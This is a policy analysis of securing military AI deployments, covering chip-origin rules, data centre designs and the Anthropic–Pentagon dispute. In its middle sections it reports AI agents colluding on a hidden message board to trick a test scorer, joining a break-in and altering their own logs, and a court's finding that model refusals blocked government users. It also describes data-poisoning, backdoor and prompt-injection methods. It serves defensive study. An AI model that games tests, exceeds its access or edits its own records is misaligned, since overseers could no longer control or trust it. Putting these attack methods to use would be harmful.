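Lawmakers have tried to exclude suspect equipment by its country of origin. The US House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (Bill Sponsor, 2026), as it left committee in June, would apply such a rule to private data centres on military land. Under section 2825, the Secretary of Defense could lease land for them only if the lease banned equipment with any "significant component" made in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or by a company under their jurisdiction. Significant components include certain circuit boards, chips with features of 14 nanometres or smaller, and anything else the secretary considers a risk.

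The rule would affect two large data centre projects. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* names the investment firm Carlyle for a site at Fort Bliss, Texas, and the data centre company CyrusOne for a site at Dugway Proving Ground, Utah. The companies would pay for the buildings and run them. According to Mother Jones' *Trump’s Push to Build Data Centers for the US Military* (2026), the Army called the rule an "unworkable standard" that would drive away partners and more than $1.3 billion in private capital.

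The objection has some force. A single Chinese circuit board could put a lease in breach, and the section has no waiver, whereas the same bill's ban on Chinese optical fibre allows exceptions where no practical alternative exists. Landlord and tenant would also need to know where every part came from, but the bill only provides for a study of whether suppliers could be made to list this information. The rule's backers also have commercial interests. Quesada (2026), in *Cory Mills Unveils Amendment Protecting Military Installations From Chinese Components*, reports praise from the trade association of American circuit-board makers.

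The rule is not yet law. The House passed the bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, and Newsmax's *Army Warns House Bill Jeopardizes Data Center Plans* (2026) confirms that it included the rule. A Senate vote to begin debate on its own version had failed a week earlier. On 3 December, the Senate majority leader took a step towards attaching a negotiated defence bill to a stopgap funding measure, according to Rosenberg and Rainey's *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (2026). Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reports that some lawmakers feared the defence bill might fail for the first time in decades. It was still unclear whether the final text would keep the rule.

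If the measure passes, it will be harder for a Chinese factory to plant something in these buildings. It won't cover the leased server, which stands on the cloud company's land. Country of origin is also only a rough guide to safety, since SolarWinds is a Texas company and the boxes the NSA opened came from an American maker.

### States that must buy foreign chips

The companies that design the leading AI chips are mostly American, so the US government has less reason than others to fear that one of them is acting on a secret government order. Almost every other country's army has to consider that possibility. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, after members of the US Congress had proposed requiring exported AI chips to report their location. NVIDIA replied that its chips have no backdoors or kill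 switches. China published no evidence of a backdoor, and NVIDIA had no practical way to prove that there wasn't one.

China can turn to its own chip makers, though their products are less advanced. A smaller state can't realistically afford to make a competitive AI chip, but it can limit what a foreign one can do. Encryptors, data diodes and devices that limit outgoing traffic are simple enough to build from older chips, perhaps domestically. Placed around the server, they make it hard for a backdoor in the GPU to send secrets out. The state could also compare answers from American and Chinese hardware, assuming the two governments are unlikely to cooperate on a Trojan. This would probably be politically impossible for a NATO member, and the state would have to isolate each machine as if it were hostile.

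None of this protects against sabotage or a supplier that withdraws its support, so the state also needs spare parts and a way to work without the model. An alliance with the maker's government reduces the risk of sabotage more than the risk of spying. According to the Washington Post, the CIA's targets through Crypto AG included NATO members Spain, Greece, Turkey and Italy.

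## What can still go wrong when every protection works?

Even if the leased server's chips are genuine, the guards do their job and no technician takes a bribe, attestation shows only that the approved model is running on the approved software. The model's answers may still be unsound, and its users may still be breaking the law. An enemy can hijack the model through its training text or the reports it reads, and officers with a valid login can misuse it.

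### A poisoned model passes every check

In a poisoning attack, an attacker adds documents to a model's training text so that the trained model behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. If the army encrypts and approves such a model, every later signature is valid and the server runs the model with its backdoor intact.

In October 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many documents an attacker needs to poison a language model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each document contained ordinary text, a trigger word and several hundred random tokens, which taught the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. A hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250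 worked on every size of model, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

This was an easy case, because gibberish is simple to teach and to notice, and the largest model was less than a fifth the size of the army's. A backdoor that makes a model underestimate one brigade might take more documents to plant, but the developer might struggle to remove it. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The usual safety training did not remove the behaviour.

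If the Pentagon goes ahead with training models on classified data, it may give the enemy a new way to poison those models. Classified data include messages intercepted from the enemy, so a foreign service that knew which of its radio links the army was listening to could transmit poisoned documents over them.

Pleasants (2026), a US Army Reserve officer, points out in *When AI Turns Against the Machine* that a backdoor in a widely shared model spreads to every system built on it. Pleasants wants defence buyers to demand a record of where a model's training data and weights came from and who handled them. Such a record would work better for text from known suppliers than for text from the open web. The army can also test the model with the triggers an enemy would most want, such as the names of army units, but this would miss an arbitrary phrase that the enemy plans to broadcast later. Comparing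 important answers with those of another developer's model might catch errors caused by a backdoor, unless both models learned from the same poisoned text.

### Hostile instructions in an intercepted report

A language model receives its instructions and the documents it processes as one stream of text, and nothing reliably marks which words are instructions. An attacker can therefore put an instruction in a document the model will read, without any access to the server. Security researchers call this prompt injection. If an intercepted supply report ends with a sentence telling the model to leave the fuel convoy out of its summary, the analyst may never learn about the convoy.

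In 2025, Andy Zou and colleagues, from the security company Gray Swan and other organisations, reported on a public competition to test such attacks. Participants attacked 22 AI models acting as agents in 44 realistic scenarios. They made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 of them got an agent to break its rules, for example by giving out private data. Every model failed some of the time. Instructions hidden in material the agent read worked several times as often as instructions typed in directly.

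Newer models are harder to fool, but an enemy can keep trying. If one message in 100 works, an enemy who sends 300 has a 95% chance of fooling the model at least once.

Images can carry instructions too. In August 2025, researchers at the security company Trail of Bits hid text in pictures so that it became legible only when an AI system shrank the pictures for processing. A person looking at the originals would not have noticed the text. It made one of Google's AI tools send a user's calendar entries to an outside address.

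The damage depends on what the model is allowed to do. A model that only writes summaries can mislead the analyst, but one that can also search secret files and send messages can leak those files. In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented CaMeL, a system in which one model plans the work from the user's request alone and a second reads the untrusted documents but can't use tools. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. With this design, an intercepted report could not start a search of the army's files. It could still distort its own summary, so analysts should read the original before acting on anything important.

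### AI agents as insiders

An AI agent with a login to a military network can exceed its authority without any enemy's help. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack, most often to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

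The investigation was narrow. According to an extract reprinted by beSpacific (2026), three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and concentrated on a single week. Their agreement with the company excluded the question of how well its safeguards had worked.

An air gap would have kept these agents away from Hugging Face but would not have stopped them from talking to each other, because they set up their message board on an internal system. According to Greenblatt, the agents also changed some logs of their own actions that were within their reach, but the investigators did not see them change the records from which the transcripts came. An army that uses agents should therefore keep their logs on a system the agents can't reach. Each agent, like each vehicle in the field, should also have its own login, with an expiry date and access only to what its task requires.

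### What could Anthropic do to Claude?

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about both misuse and hijacking. Anthropic wanted to forbid two uses of its model, Claude, and the Pentagon feared that the company might tamper with the model to enforce those limits.

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the terms for defence users, which permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the defence department demanded a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing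 law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The department gave itself six months to remove Claude. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed.

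In a court filing quoted in Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*, the department argued that Anthropic "could attempt to disable its technology" or change the model's behaviour before or during an operation. In a memo, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, also warned of hidden backdoors. Michael was alarmed that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. Media reports in the court record connected this with the capture of Venezuela's president in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). Before the department designated it a supply chain risk, Anthropic told the department that it had no objection to Claude's use in that operation.

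Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, said in a sworn declaration that the company has no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" (AI News, *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War*, 2026). He said its staff can't log in to a department system to change or disable the model, can't see what military users type, and can't update the model without the approval of the government and its cloud provider.

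The government did not rebut this evidence. A deployed model stays the same until someone replaces it, and the department and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. The government's lawyers then changed their argument, writing that access to the running model was not the department's "true concern" and that the danger was a poisoned new version. The poisoning experiments show that such a backdoor is technically possible, but any AI supplier could plant one. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its remaining objection was that the department distrusted the company.

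### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had used two laws at once, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Ruling of 27 August 2026 | Ruling of 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit), 2–1 |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
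| What they might do | Sabotage, add unwanted functions maliciously, or otherwise "subvert" a system | The same, or extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Does it require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Free speech | The government retaliated for criticism | The government acted because of a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

In August, Judge Rita Lin found that § 3252 was aimed at covert sabotage, not open disagreement over a contract. She saw no basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model and concluded that the government wanted to make an example of a critic. She made her earlier temporary order against the government permanent, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed the company that "we are very close here".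 The government was also still discussing cooperation on Mythos, another Anthropic model.

The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of § 3252 but found § 4713 broader. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's good intentions don't matter. The court also found that such restrictions had blocked government users more than once (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). At least one set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, came from the ordinary commercial Claude, not the version for national security users. The court responded to the point about the missing kill switch by saying that the department can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". It needs new versions, and each would contain whatever Anthropic had trained into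 it.

The court was right about new versions. But refusals that a supplier announces are much less dangerous than a hidden backdoor, because the department can find them by testing and buy another model.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She would have limited "manipulate" to deliberately subversive and deceptive acts because it appears beside words like "sabotage". She warned that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The National Law Review says the ruling could cover any software company that can push an update or cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

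Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Michael said on CNBC that the company was still "definitely" a supply chain risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two in the court record. He also said that Claude was no longer in use for "war activities".

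### The supplier can't see misuse either

Isolation protects the department from Anthropic, but it also prevents Anthropic from checking whether the department keeps its promises. In the commercial version of Claude, safeguards detect some harmful requests as they happen and can intervene. In the version for national security users, the safeguard only records a risk score for each request. It can't block anything, and Anthropic can't read the scores. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states that the company can't enforce its usage policy in military deployments or directly see how the military uses the model.

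If an agency had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a whistle-blower, a journalist or a contractor who mentioned it. Asking contractors questions was one of the few checks Anthropic had left, and the Pentagon cited such a question as a reason to distrust the company.

Giving the supplier access to the requests would create worse problems. Its staff would see secret questions, foreign intelligence services would try to recruit them, and the connection could let an attacker in. Giving the risk scores to an independent body that has security clearances and cannot change the model is safer. The body could ask to see the requests behind suspicious scores, and the supplier would learn only whether the army had kept to the contract.

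### Checks on people with a valid login

The army can make misuse harder in several ways, and all of them have gaps.

| Check | What it can stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person control | An analyst acting alone | Two people who follow the same unlawful order |
| Split key | One office starting the model or changing its rules alone | Offices that cooperate |
| Key bound to a policy | Running the model without the agreed filter and log | Unlawful use that the filter can't recognise |
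| Tamper-evident log | Secret changes to the record | Misuse that nobody looks for |

**Two-person control** means that a second person must approve an action. Requiring approval for every question would halt the analysts' work, so the army should reserve it for a few decisions, such as connecting the model to a new database or a weapon. The second person must understand the request, unlike many of Microsoft's digital escorts, and should not report to the same commander as the person making it.

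**Split keys** enforce this kind of control mathematically. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to divide a key so that, for example, any two of three holders can rebuild it. Suppose the key is 42. The army picks a random number, 17, and calculates points on the line *y* = 42 + 17*x*. The commander gets the point at *x* = 1, which is 59, the army's inspectors get the point at *x* = 2, which is 76, and an outside body gets the point at *x* = 3, which is 93. Any two holders can use their points to draw the line and find the key, which is its value at *x* = 0. One holder can't, because many lines pass through a single point. Real systems use far larger numbers and calculate with remainders, so a single share reveals nothing about the key. If a missile destroys one holder's office, the other two can still start the model. But the whole key is on the server once the model is running,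 so splitting it controls who can start the model but doesn't limit what they ask it.

**A key bound to a policy** gives stronger protection. The army's key broker already refuses to give keys to servers with unapproved software. If the approved software includes a filter and a logging program, a unit that removes either one can't obtain the key for the weights. The key could also expire every day, and the broker could renew it only after the independent body receives the previous day's log. Whoever controls the broker can change the policy, so changes should require two shares of a split key.

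The filter can enforce only rules that a program can check, such as a block on domestic phone records or a limit of 50 named people a day for each analyst. It can't judge whether a search is lawful. A limit per analyst also does little against an organised programme, because 1,000 analysts who each stay within it can look up 50,000 people a day. The filter would also need a limit for the whole system.

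When an outside body relies on policy-bound keys to restrain the army itself, the army becomes the potential attacker. It has physical access to its own servers, so it could fit an interposer like the one in the TEE.fail attack and take the decrypted weights. It could also run a different model, because capable ones are free to download. Policy-bound keys can restrain an analyst or a unit, but not a government determined to get around them.

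**A tamper-evident log** reveals changes to old entries. Each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so changing one entry changes every hash that follows. If the army sends the latest hash to the independent body every evening, it can't change earlier entries without the body noticing. But the log shows only what the logging program recorded, so that program has to be part of the attested software.

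Somebody also has to read the log. If 1,000 analysts each make 50 searches a day and checking one takes 30 seconds, a full review takes more than 400 hours of work a day. Checking a random 1% sample takes about four hours, but an analyst who makes 20 improper searches then has only an 18% chance of being caught. A surveillance programme with 10,000 searches is almost certain to be caught. Automatic risk scores could help reviewers find more of the small cases.

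In 2013, the NSA's inspector general told the US Senate about 12 confirmed cases since 2003 in which people had deliberately misused the agency's interception systems, several of them to look up partners or former partners. On his first day with access, one man searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend, and an audit found the searches four days later. Other cases came to light only because the person confessed.

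### The precedent of nuclear locks

Armed forces have accepted technical limits on their own people before. In 1960, members of a US congressional committee visited NATO bases and found American nuclear weapons on allied aircraft, in some cases guarded by a single American sentry. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for the American nuclear weapons in Europe. These locks, called permissive action links, keep a weapon from arming until someone enters a code. The troops with the weapon receive the code only with an authorised order. Later versions disable the weapon after a few wrong attempts.

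The locks show that a military can keep a weapon close to the front while a distant authority controls its use. They protect against a thief, a rogue officer or an ally who seizes the weapon. Policy-bound keys could provide similar control over a model in a vehicle or at an allied base.

The comparison fails in other ways:

- A nuclear weapon needs a decision once, if ever, while an AI model answers thousands of questions a day.
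- Entering the code can authorise only one kind of act. The same AI model can plan a supply route or pick out political opponents, and the permission to run it is the same for both.
- Nobody can copy a bomb by plugging in a memory stick. A copied model runs without its lock.
- The codes enforce the president's authority, so they offer no protection against an unlawful order from the president. With AI, the misuse that critics fear most, such as mass surveillance, would probably come from the top.

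Splitting the key and keeping one share outside the chain of command would protect against unlawful orders from the top, but nuclear locks offer no precedent for this arrangement.

### Speed and command authority

The main argument for requiring logs and second approvals is that AI removes an older check on governments, which was their need for many people's cooperation. A government that wanted to examine the lives of a million people used to need a large staff, some of whom might refuse or talk to a journalist. At an hour per file, the work would take more than 500 people a year. If a model takes ten seconds per file, ten servers can finish in 12 days, and a handful of people can run them. Logs and second approvals restore part of the older check because more people could learn what was done.

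Many officers would object that a check can work well in an office and still get soldiers killed in combat. A missile that flies at 1,000 metres per second and appears on radar 20 kilometres away arrives in 20 seconds. If the model directing the defence needs a second approval that takes 30 seconds, the approval comes too late. An enemy could also prevent the approval by jamming the link to the approver or bombing the approver's office.

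The history of nuclear locks suggests that armed forces will work around checks they consider too slow. The US Navy had no such locks on its submarine missiles until the 1990s, because a submarine might not be able to receive a code after an attack. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, said that the Air Force kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977 to avoid delaying a launch, though the Air Force denies this.

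The other objection is that elected leaders and the officers under them answer for military decisions, while a company or an outside inspector does not. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold a "veto power" over the department. According to Michael, Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that the department could call to ask permission if it needed an exception to a restriction. The company denies that it wanted a role in approving operations, but an officer in the middle of one would have good reason to object to making such a call. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues on behalf of the America First Policy Institute that a supplier creates uncertainty in operations when it reserves control over lawful uses. The appeals court likewise left it to the president and the secretary to balance the risks.

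These objections are strong against a supplier's veto and against approvals in the middle of a battle. They are much weaker against a log that someone reads a week later, because the log doesn't delay any shots. They are also weak against a second approval for connecting a model to citizens' records, since that decision can nearly always wait a day. For cases in between, the army could allow an emergency override that takes effect at once and automatically notifies the reviewers. Commanders might come to use the override routinely, so the reviewers should publish how often it is used.

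The reviewers also need protection from the people they review. Britain gives a similar task to a senior judge, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, whose office inspects how agencies use their surveillance powers. In the United States, the Pentagon's inspector general would be an obvious choice, but President Trump dismissed the one in office in January 2025, along with more than a dozen other inspectors general.

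## What would a site built to withstand a leading state look like?

To keep out one of the most capable states, an army would have to combine a guarded building, an air gap and protected chips at one site and leave no weak points between them. Two designs for such a site appeared in 2026, and both are still plans. Thiergart and colleagues drafted a standard for Security Level 5 (SL5), the top of RAND's scale. It is meant mainly for companies that develop AI models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a data centre that only runs finished models.

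### The SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, published version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026. Contributors include senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA. The standard assumes an attacker in OC5, RAND's top tier. It is meant mainly for AI companies whose models are about to take over their research, because a rival state would then gain most from stealing or sabotaging the models. It also treats the models as possible insider threats that might sabotage research or copy themselves out, but version 0.1 has no measures specifically against this.

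The design places small, strict networks inside a larger, looser one. The larger one, the SL5 Network, has no connection to outside networks, although encrypted links may join its own buildings. It contains Weight Enclaves, which hold the machines that use the weights directly. Each enclave must fit in one building. Hardware limits the traffic leaving it, so that stealing the weights would take too long even if nobody noticed the theft. Someone must carry larger transfers by hand on encrypted drives.

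Researchers can still work fairly freely outside the enclaves, where AI models may run experimental code in confined environments. Inside an enclave, only tested and signed programs run. Operators may not:

- connect the network to the internet or any other outside network
- write and run code interactively inside an enclave
- link two enclaves directly over a network
- give a model outside data before screening them in a separate staging area
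- bring wireless devices, cameras or microphones into the Red Zones, the SCIF-style rooms that house all the network's equipment and terminals
- leave anyone alone in a Red Zone

The racks in an enclave need shielding of 100 decibels, which lets through only a ten-billionth of the radio power.

The standard sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary office workers (level 1) to custodians of the weights (level 5). All of them fill in a private version of the US government's background questionnaire. From level 3, staff must report foreign contacts, and from level 4, travel as well. Custodians accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company. The company rescreens everyone regularly, every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5.

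Only custodians may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Every terminal must be in a Red Zone, so a company would have to clear most of its researchers as custodians or pay custodians to watch them. A later version will probably need to relax this rule.

### Why current AI chips fall short

Thiergart and colleagues want an accelerator that protects itself even when an attacker controls the server around it. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips don't do this, because they depend on the server's main processor to isolate their memory and verify their code, and the TEE.fail attack exploited that dependence. Under the standard, the accelerator would decide which memory the host can read, and not even someone with full administrator rights on the host could override it. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* still describes a design that combines protected GPUs with protected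 processors.

The chip makers also don't claim to protect against physical attacks. The standard requires tamper protection wherever data are unencrypted, including in the accelerator's computing cores and memory, but leaves the method to each organisation. Protecting each chip separately might avoid having to seal a whole rack with its pipes and cables, but the chip makers would have to do it.

Current chips also have no defence against composition attacks, in which an attacker combines individually harmless operations into a harmful sequence. Suppose the signed, approved operations include copying a block of GPU memory and sending the output buffer to the host, both of which are needed to run the model. An attacker who has hijacked the host could order the GPU to copy part of the weights into the output buffer and then send it, and both operations would pass their signature checks.

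Thiergart and colleagues see two promising remedies. The first is to have the accelerator's firmware check that operations run in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that also removes the main processor from the trusted computing base. The second is to merge many small operations into a few large programs, called fused kernels, and verify that no combination of them can leak data. An organisation could do this without the chip maker's help, but its software would become harder to write. Nobody yet knows whether either remedy would be practical for training as well as for running models.

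Better chips will take years. Makers have to build these features in before tapeout, when a finished design goes to the factory, so customers have to ask for them while the design can still change. Even then, an accelerator built to the standard would accept any firmware its manufacturer had signed. An army that fears a secret government order to the manufacturer should also demand that the chip check for the army's own signature on the firmware, which the Caliptra design allows.

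### RAND's inference data centre

RAND's proposed data centre would only run finished models. It would need no researchers, experiments or new code, which removes most of what makes a development site hard to defend. The data centre would be divided into strictly separated partitions, connected by data diodes and formally verified protocols, meaning protocols mathematically proven to behave as specified. Engineers would develop the security-critical parts from concept to circuits and give them only the functions they need.

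Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, describe how a team can arrive at such a design. Comer works at RAND, and their slides from March 2026 probably show an earlier stage of the same project. They start from the losses the owner wants to prevent, not from a list of threats. They then write down every step in the data centre's work, remove all the steps and features it can do without, and set rules for what remains. The result resembles a factory that makes one product:

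- The service tolerates delays and interruptions.
- The software is fixed, and there is no networking.
- The equipment is custom-built for its purpose.
- Staff restrict what anyone may physically bring in.
- As few people as possible work on site.

Comer and Young argue that adding controls to general-purpose equipment has "limited upside". This is reasonable, because an ordinary operating system supports thousands of devices and functions that a language model never uses, and a flaw in any of them may let an attacker in.

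For the leased server, a question might enter through a diode and reach a small device that accepts only plain text of limited length. The device would pass the text to the partition containing the model, and the answer would leave through another diode. As with any pair of diodes, an attacker could still try to hide instructions in the questions and secrets in the answers. Security would therefore depend heavily on the devices between the partitions, so they should be simple enough to verify.

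RAND writes that such sites can be built today with proven technologies, which is plausible for diodes, guarded rooms and simple checking devices. This claim also suggests that the design doesn't have to wait for self-protecting accelerators, presumably because a GPU behind one-way links has few ways to leak anything. But RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping next, so an army couldn't order a finished site.

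| | SL5 standard | RAND's inference data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Developing, training and using models within one organisation | Running finished models |
| Attackers | The most capable states, including their recruits among the staff | The most capable states |
| Aims | Confidentiality, integrity and availability | Confidentiality and integrity |
| New software | After testing and signing | None in normal operation |
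| Data leaving | Through a limit on outgoing traffic | Through one-way links |
| Exists today | Draft standard, building rules, encryptors, staff levels | Architecture and basic technologies |
| Still to be built | Self-protecting accelerators, reliable screening of outside data | Detailed design, purpose-built parts, prototype |

The SL5 team is also building mock data centres with leading AI companies, according to a staff profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

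### The leased server under both designs

Under either design, the server could not stay in the cloud company's ordinary hall. Under the SL5 standard, it would go in an enclave and the analysts' terminals would go in Red Zones. An army could use its existing security clearances in place of the standard's five levels.

The analysts could still chat with the model, but answers would arrive more slowly when many of them used it at once. Suppose 50 analysts ask a question at the same moment and each answer has 300 tokens. A server that produces 1,000 tokens per second finishes in 15 seconds. If the army limits outgoing traffic to 5 kilobits per second, only about 156 tokens get out each second, and the last answer arrives after 96 seconds. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The standard suggests keeping this reasoning inside the enclave, which would cut the traffic by 90%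 if the reasoning were nine times as long as the answer.

New reports would also arrive later, because every intercepted message has to pass automatic screening for hidden instructions and poisoned text. If 10,000 messages arrive each day, the screening flags 1%, and a person needs ten minutes to review each flagged message, the reviewers have almost 17 hours of work a day. An urgent warning could be delayed in their queue. Software patches would wait for testing and a signature, even when the flaws they fix were already public.

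The biggest loss would be connectivity. The analysts couldn't search the web, and someone would have to carry their assessments to any headquarters on another network. Nobody in a vehicle in the field could use the model, since the terminal would need a Red Zone around it.

RAND's design could be much slower if the finished site tolerated as much delay as Comer and Young's slides allow. Suppose it took in questions and released answers once an hour. A question would wait 30 minutes on average to get in, and its answer would come out an hour later. A follow-up question would just miss that exchange and wait an hour for the next one, so three questions in a row would take about five and a half hours. This would suit a nightly review of thousands of reports, but not an officer trying to understand an attack in progress. RAND also recommends its design for emergency response, which would need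 much more frequent exchanges.

With fixed software, the army would not have to test patches, but known flaws would remain, and it would rely on the partitions to keep attackers away from them. It might also have to wait for the site's next rebuild to install a better model. Repairs would be slow because few people would work there. In a site with 1,000 GPUs that each fail once in ten years, about 25 would fail between quarterly visits, so the builders would have to install spares from the start.

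### What the SL5 authors have not settled

Thiergart and colleagues list many open questions, some of which are easier for an army than for a company.

It is unclear whether private certification is worth much. Under the standard, the company's chief security officer or the site's security manager certifies the building, and both work for the company that wants to open it. An army can send government inspectors. It can also use police and intelligence records that a company can't see to vet people, and the authors doubt that private vetting is enough against a leading state. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also limit how closely companies can monitor employees.

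The draft also leaves open which grade of encryption the links between buildings need. It currently requires FIPS 140-3 Level 3, a grade for unclassified government systems. The NSA's Type 1 devices meet a higher standard, but only the government and its contractors can get them. An army should therefore use Type 1, though even then it is uncertain whether any long-distance link can withstand a leading state. The draft doesn't settle that question even for links with two encryptors in series from different suppliers.

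If such links prove unsafe, couriers would have to replace them. A courier carrying one 20-terabyte drive a day moves an average of almost 2 gigabits per second, which is plenty for delivering a new model to a reserve site. But computers that train a model together normally exchange results many times a minute, and with couriers they would have to wait a day between exchanges.

Using two encryptors at each end also makes the link less reliable if every device is "fail-closed", meaning that it blocks all traffic when it breaks. If each device is out of order 0.1% of the time, the link is down for about 35 hours a year, rather than about 18 with one device at each end. The backup arrangement is still undecided.

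The limit on outgoing traffic is harder to set for the army in the example. The standard gives no figure and assumes that the weights are much larger than the useful output. At the 32 kilobits per second that the leased server needs, a thief would take almost 16 years to send out a 2-terabyte model but less than seven months to send out the army's 70-gigabyte model. The army would have to accept a lower limit or replace its model often. If the weights aren't much larger than the useful output, the standard calls for other controls but doesn't specify them.

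The army also has no better defence against poisoned text than a company does. The paper requires screening, but describes the best available defences as insufficient against sophisticated attackers and says it is unclear whether research will solve the problem. This defence is probably the weakest part of the design for a military user, because an army that analyses intercepted messages has to accept text that its enemy wrote.

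The design leaves open whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, whether the racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding, and how far separate Red Zones may share power and cooling. A builder needs those answers early, because changing a finished building is expensive.

### What US law and NIST require

American law doesn't require any site to meet SL5. Section 1513 of the *FY2026 NDAA*, enacted on 18 December 2025, orders the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI systems that the department acquires. The framework covers physical and digital security and protects weights, source code, training data, training methods and the software that tests a model. It must address insiders, counterfeit parts, poisoned data, tampering and theft.

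The secretary must then change the procurement rules, or do something similar, so that contractors follow the framework. This applies to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI for the department, so it would include the cloud company that leases out the server. The strictest requirements must protect AI about as well as national security systems, which include classified networks, are protected. The full SL5 standard is planned to build on Impact Level 6, the department's grade for secret data in the cloud, so it would start at roughly the law's highest level.

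The section sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. Its only fixed date is for a progress update to the congressional defence committees within 180 days (by 16 June 2026), which the department doesn't have to publish. In late October the department was still ordering a study of the building requirements for commercial AI on classified networks, which suggests it had not yet settled at least that part.

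NIST's draft SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), deals with AI data centres in general. It divides a data centre into zones for computing, storage, access and management, and compares the centre's risks with those of scientific supercomputers. It covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, power and cooling, suppliers and staff to a separate project, although a leading state could attack through any of them.

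The NIST draft also starts from a very different kind of site, a typical data centre that serves outside users through a gateway and fetches data from external sources. The SL5 standard requires both air gaps and limits on the rate of incoming and outgoing traffic, whereas the NIST draft says only that sensitive data sometimes require air gaps and that some high-security sites can limit traffic rates.

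NIST's guidance applies to national security systems only if the officials responsible for them approve it, but it may still reach military suppliers indirectly. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, a legal commentary, notes that earlier NIST guidance ended up in government contracts and says the final version of this draft may too. Section 1513 also directs the Pentagon to draw on the NIST series that includes the draft. The public could comment on the draft until 25 September 2026.

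### Would anyone use such a site?

Critics of strict security can argue that such a site would be so slow and expensive that people would avoid it. Congress addressed this concern in section 1513, which requires the secretary to weigh the benefit of each security rule against the harm of slowing AI development. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, writing about how to protect research know-how, also describe heavy burdens in stopping the most capable states. These could include isolated buildings and limits on remote work, travel and communication, and some measures might need government support and years of preparation. The SL5 standard includes no cost estimate.

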